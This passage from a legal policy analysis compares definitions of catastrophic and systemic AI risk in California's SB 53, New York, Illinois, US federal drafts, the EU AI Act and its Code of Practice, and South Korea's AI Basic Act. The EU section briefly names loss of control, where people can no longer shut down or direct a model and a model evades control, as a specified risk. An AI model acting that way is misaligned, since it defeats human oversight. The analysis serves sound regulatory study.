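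SB 53 also moved the likelihood requirement into the definition of the risk. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" by the harm alone, and its duties set the required likelihood by referring to an "unreasonable risk" of that harm. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" requires a "foreseeable and material risk". Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable usually involves weighing it against the benefits of taking it and the burden of avoiding it. A model's usefulness does not make a risk less material, so a developer cannot cite the model's benefits to leave a material risk out of an assessment.

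### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 does not define "single incident". Suppose an autonomous program breaks into 300 hospitals over three weeks, and 30 of them each lose two patients as a result. The campaign passes the threshold if it counts as one incident, because it has killed 60 people. But if each break-in is a separate incident, none passes, because none has killed more than two. The July text would have avoided this problem, because "scheme, or course of conduct" clearly covers a campaign.

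Similar disputes arise in insurance. After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, the leaseholder and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two, because the policies paid per occurrence. A casualty count is likewise precise only after someone has decided which casualties to count together.

Some limit like "single incident" is still useful because it keeps the definition focused on disasters rather than an accumulation of separate injuries. Without it, a model with 500 million users would pass a threshold of 50 people if it contributed to the serious injury of about one user in ten million. A product could therefore reach the casualty figure just by being popular, although the injuries would still have to occur through a listed pathway.

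The grammar of the sentence is also ambiguous. No comma separates "arising from a single incident" from the property clause before it, so a reader could apply those words only to the billion-dollar threshold. On that reading, deaths in separate incidents could be added together, and they would not need a listed pathway, because the pathways are part of the same phrase. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and the committee applies the single-incident condition to both kinds of harm. The later federal FRONTIER Act has a comma before "arising", which US courts often treat as a sign that a phrase applies to everything before it.

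### What the exclusions remove

The exclusion for publicly accessible information is the one most likely to affect a developer's assessment. It covers a poison recipe that a model repeats from a library book. If the model combines fragments from 40 papers into one working protocol, no earlier source contains the information in a "substantially similar form", and the exclusion probably does not apply. The committee similarly contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that could guide the person through making a new pathogen.

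SB 53 broadens SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information in one way and narrows it in another. SB 1047 excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it. SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person, so a dissertation that only a specialist would find may count as publicly accessible. However, SB 1047 accepted any source other than a covered model, which could have included a smaller AI model, while SB 53 requires a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's small, free model gives the same ones.

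Developers need not count risks from lawful federal government activity, such as a military operation that uses their models. This exclusion does not cover the activity of state agencies or foreign governments. Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a developer whose model is a minor component of someone else's product.

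A separate section of the act excludes lost share value, and New York's amended law has the same exclusion. Without it, bad news about a large company could satisfy the property test, since a 0.04 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $3 trillion erases $1.2 billion in market value. With the exclusion, an attack that destroyed $300 million of a company's data and cut its market value by $20 billion would count as a loss of $300 million.

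Lost income is harder to classify. A cyberattack that shut down factories for a week might cost $5 billion in lost production but damage little equipment. SB 1047 referred to "damage" from attacks on critical infrastructure without limiting it to property, so the whole $5 billion might have counted. SB 53 requires damage to, or loss of, property. It defines property to include intangible property, but a court would have to decide whether lost production qualifies.

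### New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least one billion dollars in damage. California's July text was almost the same, but required more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

The amendment of March 2026 replaced this definition with California's. This lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 to 51 people and changed the defined term from a harm to a risk. New York probably did not reconsider the number separately, since it adopted the rest of California's definition too. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. All three state laws include the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with the first federal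 draft.

A developer can therefore largely use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states. If each state had kept its own casualty threshold, the same potential accident with 75 casualties could have counted as catastrophic in one state but not in another.

A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same scope thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring the proposal back.

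### Two drafts in Congress

The state definition reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft set the thresholds at more than 50 casualties and more than $1 billion, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft did not require the harm to arise from a single incident.

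This omission could have made the federal definition much wider than the state ones. Suppose autonomous agents running on one model defraud ten million people of $101 each, in separate conversations over two years, for a total loss of $1.01 billion. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that these are ten million small incidents. The developer could not have argued this under the June draft, as long as theft by an autonomous model remained a listed pathway.

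The sponsors restored the condition a month later in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23. Its definition closely follows California's and has the same exclusions, including the one for lost share value. The main differences are in the weapons pathway, where the drafters added "cyber weapon" to the list. This pathway applies even when a person directs the model throughout, so the bill would cover at least some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 leaves out. The bill's list of definitions does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a program that scans a network for weaknesses would be a cyber weapon or an ordinary security tool.

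The FRONTIER Act also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This could cover simpler help, such as explaining to a beginner why an experiment failed, as long as the beginner could not have found the explanation elsewhere. But the developer of a chatbot that is open to everyone could argue that the chatbot's assistance is itself publicly available. The exclusion for public information avoids this problem by requiring a source other than a foundation model. A court might read the same limit into the assistance pathway, but it would be safer to state the limit there explicitly.

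The federal bill also brings back the weighing of risks against benefits, which SB 53 had left out of its definition. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. This risk belongs in the assessment because the attack would exceed the threshold of 50 people, but the threshold does not help anyone decide whether faster drug research is worth the expected loss. The bill uses a numeric threshold to select risks and a qualitative standard to determine how much protection against them is enough.

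Congress has not voted on these proposals. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee on the day of its introduction, and the legislative tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending in Energy and Commerce. Trahan's revised version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Without the full text, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether she has kept the casualty definition. Her plan to let stronger state laws survive would also allow a state to keep a lower casualty threshold, such as ten deaths, than the federal law sets.

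Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both houses. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats may get help from some Republicans but will face a president who has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass another proposal, his AI Kill Switch Act, before the session ends and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

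### The case for numbers

Supporters of SB 53 could defend its definition as a way to keep the law narrow. After the veto of SB 1047, the committee presented the new bill as much narrower and "very light-touch". It justified the choice of risks using the governor's working group's concept of marginal risk, under which legislators should focus on dangers beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed pathway involves something that used to require expert knowledge, such as designing a pathogen or carrying out a large cyberattack.

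This is a good reason for having pathways, but it does little to justify the number, because a model that helps a beginner poison 30 people also adds a danger that search engines did not. The justification for a casualty threshold is instead that a law about catastrophes should leave smaller harms to other laws, such as criminal law and product liability. That supports having some threshold but gives no reason to choose 50 over 20 or 100.

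SB 53's numeric casualty threshold gives developers clearer notice than SB 1047's "mass casualties" did. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to look for the meaning of that phrase in other statutes or wait for a court to define it, and a competitor might have read it differently. Under SB 53, both know that a plausible accident with 30 casualties is below the threshold and one with 300 is above it. The number also helps employees decide whether the whistleblower protections apply, because they can compare the expected casualties with a published figure and do not have to persuade the company that a danger feels catastrophic. The remaining uncertainty is about probability, causation and pathways.

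A number may also make political agreement easier, because both sides can bargain over it and know what they have conceded. The evidence for this is mixed. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, became law, and Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, supported it. But SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which probably mattered far more to developers than the casualty figure. In September, two industry groups still opposed SB 53 and three others opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The committee's list of concessions is mostly about audits, penalties, scope and exemptions, and contains no evidence that opponents cared much whether the threshold was 50 or 100.

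The best argument for the current figures is that several governments can share them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the June draft as a way to "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. A figure is easy to copy exactly and means the same in every state's courts. If three states had enacted "serious harm" instead, their courts and agencies could have interpreted it in three different ways.

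Industry groups often complain that definitions differ between states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, that states could define AI products differently and leave developers uncertain. This objection is weak when applied to the state definitions of catastrophic risk, which are nearly identical. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, opposes broad federal preemption but told the same panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This suggests that even people who support state experiments may see little value in 50 different definitions of catastrophe.

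The shared text is harder to correct, however, because California, New York and Illinois would each have to pass a bill to bring human-directed cyberattacks back into their definitions. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of these attacks by adding two words, but only under federal law.

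## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires developers of the most capable models, whom it calls providers, to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines the term in one sentence without figures, and the Act has no equivalent of California's thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission (the EU's executive), describes how providers can carry out this duty.

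### Article 3(65) phrase by phrase

Article 3(2) separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An even chance of an accident that kills 20 people and a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 both have an expected toll of ten deaths. California's definition excludes the accident with 20 deaths however likely it is, while Article 3(2) has no such cut-off.

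A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition therefore first limits systemic risk to frontier models and only then refers to harm. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) ask why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced systems, since older models can cause it too.

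A looser reading would avoid this problem. It would count any capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models also have it, so any large risk from machine-written text could qualify. Hacker and colleagues consider this reading in an early draft of their paper and reluctantly reject it. If ordinary text generation were enough, it would make little sense for the code of practice to list more specialized capabilities, such as offensive hacking, or for the Commission's guidelines to let a provider use benchmark results to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

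The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society in general. Reach alone is not enough, because the definition of "risk" requires some harm, although a literal reading of the "or" could suggest that a popular but harmless model poses a systemic risk. The Act does not specify how much harm makes an impact "significant".

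The act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, even when the harm is to health or democracy. Hacker and colleagues think this is because the EU adopted the act under Article 114 of its founding treaty, which allows it to harmonize rules for the internal market. They object that discrimination or damage to public debate may have little measurable market impact. For the gravest harms, this objection is probably weaker than it looks, because the definition treats harm to health or rights as one way in which a market impact arises. A provider could hardly argue that an epidemic falls outside the definition because it concerns health and not trade. It would have a better chance of excluding a diffuse harm, such as a gradual loss of trust in the newspapers of one small member state.

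The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. A security flaw in a model that powers 5,000 products clearly meets this condition. An epidemic spreads from person to person, not through software, so it meets the condition only if "propagated" refers to the model's ability to help someone start one. The Commission must accept some such reading, because its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives easier development of chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk.

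Recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives further examples: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Under the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. The list of examples is open-ended and sets no amount for any of the harms. The last example fits poorly with the requirement that a risk be specific to frontier models, since less advanced models can also produce false content.

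### Classifying a model and managing its risks

The act uses "systemic risk" in two separate steps, which commentators often conflate. The first step determines whether a model belongs in the strict category. If it does, the second requires the provider to work out what harm the model could do.

| | Classifying the model | Managing its risks |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII | Article 55, read with Article 3(65) |
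| Question | Is the model among the most capable, or equivalent to them? | What grave harm could it cause, and are the safeguards sufficient? |
| Typical evidence | Training compute, benchmarks, number of users | Scenarios, tests, estimates of probability and severity |
| Who acts | The provider notifies the Commission, which can also designate models itself | The provider, which reports to the Commission's AI Office |

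Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. This threshold is the closest the provisions come to a number for "significant impact", but it measures business use rather than the number of people harmed.

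Because of the 10^25 presumption, the Commission does not have to prove that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under the European Union's *Chapter V*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

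In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticizes the thresholds as "empty" because they do not identify the risks the law is meant to prevent. That is true of the 10^25 threshold, but a provider whose model exceeds it still has to identify those risks under Article 3(65).

Hacker and colleagues would connect the two steps more closely. They argue that classification requires both high capability and a risk that meets Article 3(65). Otherwise a very capable model would fall into the category even if it could do no serious harm. The provider's right to contest the presumption supports this view, since the provider has to base its argument on systemic risk, not compute.

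The classification step may soon cover many more companies than the code's drafters expected. Carey puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 25 in 2025. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting warned that there could be hundreds of such models within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Otherwise, companies well behind the frontier will have to look for risks that are, by definition, specific to more advanced models than their own.

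The Commission has published little further guidance on systemic risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and includes only one set on general-purpose models, from July 2025. The 2026 guidelines cover transparency and, in draft, high-risk systems. The code is therefore the main guide to what systemic risk requires in practice.

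### What the Code asks providers to look for

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is voluntary. A provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although, according to the text, adherence is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duty but must show compliance in another way.

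Signatories must examine four "specified systemic risks" for every covered model, whether or not they identify those risks in their own analysis. The wording on how severe each risk must be differs considerably.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Words that set the gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Includes "significantly" lowering barriers or raising the potential impact |
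| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| Cyber offence | Enabling attacks, including on critical infrastructure | "Large-scale" and "sophisticated" |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs | Targets are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

The code's description of loss of control sets no minimum severity, so a model that ignores a command to stop sorting photographs would technically fit it. The provider can later rate the severity of such a case as low. California's law also covers a model evading control, but only for harm above its casualty or dollar threshold.

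A signatory must also search for systemic risks beyond these four. It starts from five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that range from major accidents to non-consensual intimate images and the concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides whether it is systemic.

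The chapter lists two sets of characteristics for that decision. The "essential" ones repeat Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can propagate at scale. The "contributing" ones are new. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it increases with capability or reach, if it can materialize faster than people can respond, if it sets off other risks, if the damage is hard to reverse, or if a few people can cause disproportionate harm.

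The Code assigns no weights to the contributing characteristics, which makes them a "laundry list" in Diver's sense. The essential characteristics only repeat the statute they are meant to explain. The Code directs signatories who are in doubt about the lists to interpret them in light of the act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk", which the lists were supposed to clarify.

Suppose a provider finds that its model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, and that 3,000 companies use the model in recruitment. The bias threatens a fundamental right, propagates through the value chain, and may be hard to reverse for people who lose years of employment. But older software has shown the same bias. If the provider reads "specific to high-impact capabilities" strictly, it can conclude that the risk is not systemic and end its assessment there, regardless of how many people the bias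 affects or how badly.

### Cyber offence from identification to release

Cyber offence is on the list of specified risks, so a provider can't drop it in this way. A company that has signed the Code and wants to sell a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in Europe does not have to decide whether cyberattacks are grave enough to be systemic, because the Code already classifies them as such.

The company first develops scenarios. The Code lets the company judge how many it needs and how detailed they should be, and the company writes two. In the first, a small criminal gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals share, then demands a ransom. In the second, a more skilled group uses the model to automate an attack on an electricity network. A person directs the model in both scenarios, so California's cyberattack pathway probably wouldn't cover them.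 The Code covers both because it addresses risks from "enabling" attacks, including by writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

The company next collects information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, expert interviews and studies of what competing models can do. It then tests the model. The testers must use tools similar to those of the attackers in the scenarios and draw out at least as much capability as those attackers could, so that a poor test does not make the model look harmless. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

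If the model finds the hospital flaw in three attempts out of ten, the company still has to turn that success rate into an estimate of harm. To do so, it has to model how many gangs would try to exploit the flaw, how quickly hospitals would repair the software, and what would happen to patients in the meantime.

The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, it can express the estimate as a label such as "critical", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a grid of percentages and damage in euros. The company might write that there is a 2 to 5 percent chance of damage between €500 million and €1 billion, while a competitor with the same test results could write "moderate". The Code has no table for converting one format into the other.

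For each specified risk, the company must also define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger stated mainly in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company might define them like this:

- Tier 1: the model can exploit flaws that are already public.
- Tier 2: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software.
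- Tier 3: the model can complete an attack on a well-defended network without human help.

The hypothetical model is in tier 2. At this stage the company mostly assesses the model's skill rather than deaths or losses in euros, because it can test skill before release but cannot observe casualties. The accuracy of its risk assessment therefore depends largely on whether the tiers match real harm. If hospitals are more fragile than the company believes, a tier 2 model could cause the kind of disaster the company expects only from tier 3.

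Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for tests that missed something, for later improvements in the model and for users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards such as filters or access limited to vetted customers, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. SB 53 does not require companies to find the risk acceptable before deploying a model.

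The company, however, writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify the criteria and its conclusion in a report, and identify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It normally gives the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities have not changed. After release, the company must also keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, for which the thresholds are separate and much lower.

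### How the drafts treated fundamental rights

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version of July 10, 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The main dispute was over which harms providers would have to examine. Hacker and colleagues, who favour broad coverage, describe considerable tension in the working groups. Large US companies and people concerned about existential risk wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers. Others wanted equal attention to harms that may already be affecting many vulnerable people.

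The March draft separated "selected" systemic risks, which providers had to consider, from other risks "for potential consideration". Carey points out that risks to fundamental rights were in the optional group, and regards this as a demotion. He expects companies to favour dangers they can quantify and test with technical tools, and this is seldom possible for threats to rights.

The final version partly answers this complaint. Risks to fundamental rights are now one of the five types of risk from which a signatory must compile its list, so it must at least look for them. But the four specified risks do not include discrimination, and they mention rights only as something that manipulation could undermine. A signatory may therefore conclude that none of the threats to rights it finds is systemic.

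The December and March drafts also added speed, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact to the list of factors that make a risk more serious. The final version keeps these among its contributing characteristics but is less detailed in other parts. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the drafters removed detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

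The final Code sets no casualty or damage threshold, but it does use numbers elsewhere. It says companies should protect their models against outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, which is specific enough for a security engineer to plan around. The Code could have described a large-scale cyberattack just as concretely, for instance as one that closes 20 hospitals for a week, and kept "large-scale" as the general term for comparable attacks.

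### Why describe the risk in words

The clearest advantage of the European concept is that it covers grave harms that involve no casualties or property damage. Suppose a political group uses a model to send personalized lies to five million voters and changes the result of a national election. This risk falls outside the state definitions of catastrophic risk because nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed. Under the Code, it is clearly harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess.

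Hacker and colleagues compare definitions of systemic risk from several fields and find that they often describe collective harm, which exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. If half of a country no longer believes its election results, for example, the damage to the institution is greater than the combined harm to the deceived voters, and a few thousand deceptions in the right district might be enough to cause it. No casualty threshold can capture this kind of loss, because a casualty count only adds up harms to individuals. A legislature that counted deceived voters instead would also miss part of the harm.

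A qualitative definition can also distinguish between harms with the same number of victims. The contributing characteristics give a provider reason to treat a permanent injury as more serious than a temporary one, and a sudden disaster as more serious than one that leaves time to react. SB 53 counts every death and serious injury equally. The EU definition also has no "single incident" condition, so a provider cannot exclude a hacking campaign just by counting it as 300 separate break-ins.

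The concept of systemic risk can also be updated in ways that a statutory figure cannot. The Commission can change the compute presumption and the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without the full legislative process. Experts can revise the Code without reopening the act, and the Code's chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. If models developed a dangerous new ability, the AI Office could inform signatories, who would have to consider it when identifying risks.

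Carey's example of fishing rules supports this case, though he uses it to show how scientific uncertainty enters the law. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would survive. Scientists later questioned the premise, because removing the largest fish damaged the breeding stock. A law that required fishing fleets to "protect the stock" could have accommodated the new evidence, but trawler crews would not have known which net to buy.

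This flexibility does not extend to Article 3(65). Delegated acts may not alter the essential elements of a law, so the Commission probably could not use one to remove the requirement that risks be specific to high-impact capabilities. A new code could add discrimination to the specified risks, but a provider could object that the code went beyond the statute.

### A definition tied to the frontier

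Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it measures the most advanced models against the most advanced models. The definition is circular, but it can still be applied. A rule can require the three fastest runners to take a drug test without defining "fast", provided that someone records the results. The Commission can likewise compare benchmark scores on a given date, and the compute presumption provides a fixed starting point.

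The bigger difficulty is that the frontier moves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could lose its classification because competitors release better models, according to Hacker and colleagues, even though the same customers might still be using it for the same purposes. It might even become more dangerous as OpenAI moves staff to newer products and repairs fewer flaws. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a mostly fixed standard, such as the level of the best models when the act came into force in August 2024. They say the Commission rejects any fixed level of high-impact capabilities in its guidelines.

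The moving standard is easier to defend where the danger is misuse. If 40 models can already help a criminal find software flaws, restricting one achieves little, because the criminal will use another. A version of this reasoning appears in the Code, which exempts a model from the commitment to protect against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

This defence does not work for harm that depends on where people have installed a model. If a hospital network has built its scheduling on GPT-4o, a failure there will be just as serious after 40 better models have appeared. A fixed measure of harm, such as 50 deaths, has an advantage here because it does not change when competitors release new models. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a more stable test. It imposes systemic-risk duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth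 of the population, and a rival's growth does not exempt a platform from them.

### A term from finance

The phrase "systemic risk" comes largely from banking, where it has a narrower meaning. Hacker and colleagues cite a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, who contrast the breakdown of an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of one bank caused others to fail. The risk was systemic because the banks were connected, not because any one of them was powerful.

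The AI Act instead bases systemic risk on the capabilities of a single model. Hacker and colleagues argue that this contradicts decades of research and leaves out dangers that arise from interconnection. If 200 lenders used small, similar models that all misjudged the same kind of loan, the lenders could fail together, as banks did in the 1930s. No provider would have to assess that risk, because none of the models is advanced. Yet the definition covers a person using one powerful model to make a poison, even though that harm need not involve a chain of failures.

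Carey also sees the AI Act as departing from the financial concept of systemic risk, but by widening it. Financial regulators look for failures inside a network of institutions, while the AI Act includes harm that arises when a model interacts with society. Financial regulators could learn from well-documented crises, but the comparable risks of general-purpose models are still largely speculative, which makes it hard for experts to agree on indicators.

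The loan example shows a problem with the content of the law, not only with the term "systemic risk". A test based on how widely institutions depend on similar models might help the customers of the 200 lenders, but a better label would not. Legislators may give an old word a new meaning, and Article 3(65) contains its own definition, so no court has to consult the history of banking to apply it. The EU also had reason to include weapons and loss of control, even though the label fits them poorly.

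The EU's law on financial stability also suggests how a qualitative definition could be made more specific. It names the financial system as the system at risk and describes the feared result as serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. In the AI Act, "society as a whole" could refer to hospitals, elections or the power supply. If the Commission named the systems it most wants to protect and described what failure would mean for each, providers would have a clearer standard without a universal casualty figure.

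### Providers as judges of their own risks

Carey's most serious objection is that the companies that create the danger help to define it. The act leaves much of the meaning of systemic risk to the Code, whose drafting involved more than a thousand interested parties, including the companies it would bind. The Code then leaves many of the remaining decisions to each company, which selects additional risks, defines the tiers and determines what is acceptable. In Carey's view, the law may appear to control risk while leaving the actual decisions about it open.

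Several features of the final Code limit this freedom. Independent chairs, not companies, led the drafting. A signatory must assess the four specified risks and use measurable tiers for them. It must usually admit outside evaluators and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. A casualty threshold would not remove the problem, since developers in California, where the law has one, also decide for themselves whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

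These limits work best for the specified risks, and they constrain how companies set their risk tiers more than where they set them. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one sets its unacceptable tier at the ability to attack a single hospital while the other sets it at the ability to disable a national health service. Both tiers are measurable and both companies can justify theirs carefully, but the Code contains no figure for determining which tier is wrong. California's threshold would at least give them a common casualty figure to refer to.

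The companies might disagree even if both acted in good faith. Hacker and colleagues describe a "convergence problem", identified by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, in which computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can each model systemic risk legitimately and reach incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. The AI Office sees the reports of all the signatories, while each company sees only its own in full. Over time, the Office could reduce the disagreement by comparing these reports and publishing examples of tiers that it considers too lenient.

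## Lists of domains in South Korea, Brazil and the European Union

The EU AI Act can apply to recruitment tools that other companies build on a model, even if the model's provider concludes that bias against job applicants is not a systemic risk. A separate part of the act regulates AI by use, and its list of uses includes hiring. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed in 2024 rely mainly on this kind of list.

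### How a field stands in for severity

A legislature that writes a domain list decides in advance which activities can seriously harm people when they go wrong. The law may then cover anyone who uses AI in one of those activities, without requiring them to estimate casualties. A waterworks operator, for example, does not need to calculate how many people a faulty system would poison. The type of activity is a proxy for danger, as age was in Diver's pilot example.

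The lists also treat harm to one person as serious. A wrongful arrest or an unfair mortgage refusal can never reach California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, but all three lists cover policing and lending to some extent. They also include power grids and water supplies, where a single fault could injure thousands, and the same basic duties apply to all of these domains.

All three laws have a further test to exclude minor uses of AI, because the field indicates only how much is at stake in a decision. In practice, this test depends heavily on how much the AI influences the decision. Without it, a program that corrects the spelling in job applications would be treated the same as one that rejects applicants.

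### South Korea's definition of high-impact AI

The Korean definition is in Article 2 of the AI Basic Act. In the English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, high-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that people use in a listed area. The act names ten:

- energy supply
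- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operation and management of transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
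- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh entry allows the government to add areas by presidential decree.

Most of the entries define their scope by reference to older statutes. A company that produces drinking water already has to know whether the Drinking Water Management Act applies to it, so it can easily tell whether it is in a listed area. The entry on hiring and loans does not refer to an older statute. It introduces its two examples with "such as" and has its own "significant impact" test. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column for companies new to the law, calls it the broadest entry in the list and says it might also cover promotions and insurance underwriting. The column also warns that the area depends on how a company uses AI, not on its industry. A car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is therefore in the hiring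 area.

The borrowed boundaries can leave odd gaps. The education entry stops at secondary school, so it does not cover a system that grades university finals, although failing a degree may harm a student more than a poor mark at age eight. Such a system could still qualify under the entry on rights and obligations.

Translations differ on the other half of the test. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes the test as covering systems that may have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights "or pose a risk to" them. The Korean government has not adopted the literal reading, under which any risk would be enough and the test would exclude very little.

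### The ministry's criteria and confirmation procedure

An enforcement decree and, below it, notices and guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT set out the details. According to Asia Business Daily, the draft decree of November 2025 based the decision on the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential to violate fundamental rights. The final criteria also include how often the risk arises. The ministry's guideline, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarizes, adds criteria and worked examples for each sector. The ministry published the guideline on January 22, 2026, the day the act took effect, and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert.

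According to 이, the guideline treats a system as high-impact only if it meets two tests. The company first checks whether the use falls within a listed area. It then judges the gravity of the risk by its scope, severity and possible frequency, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much a person actually intervenes.

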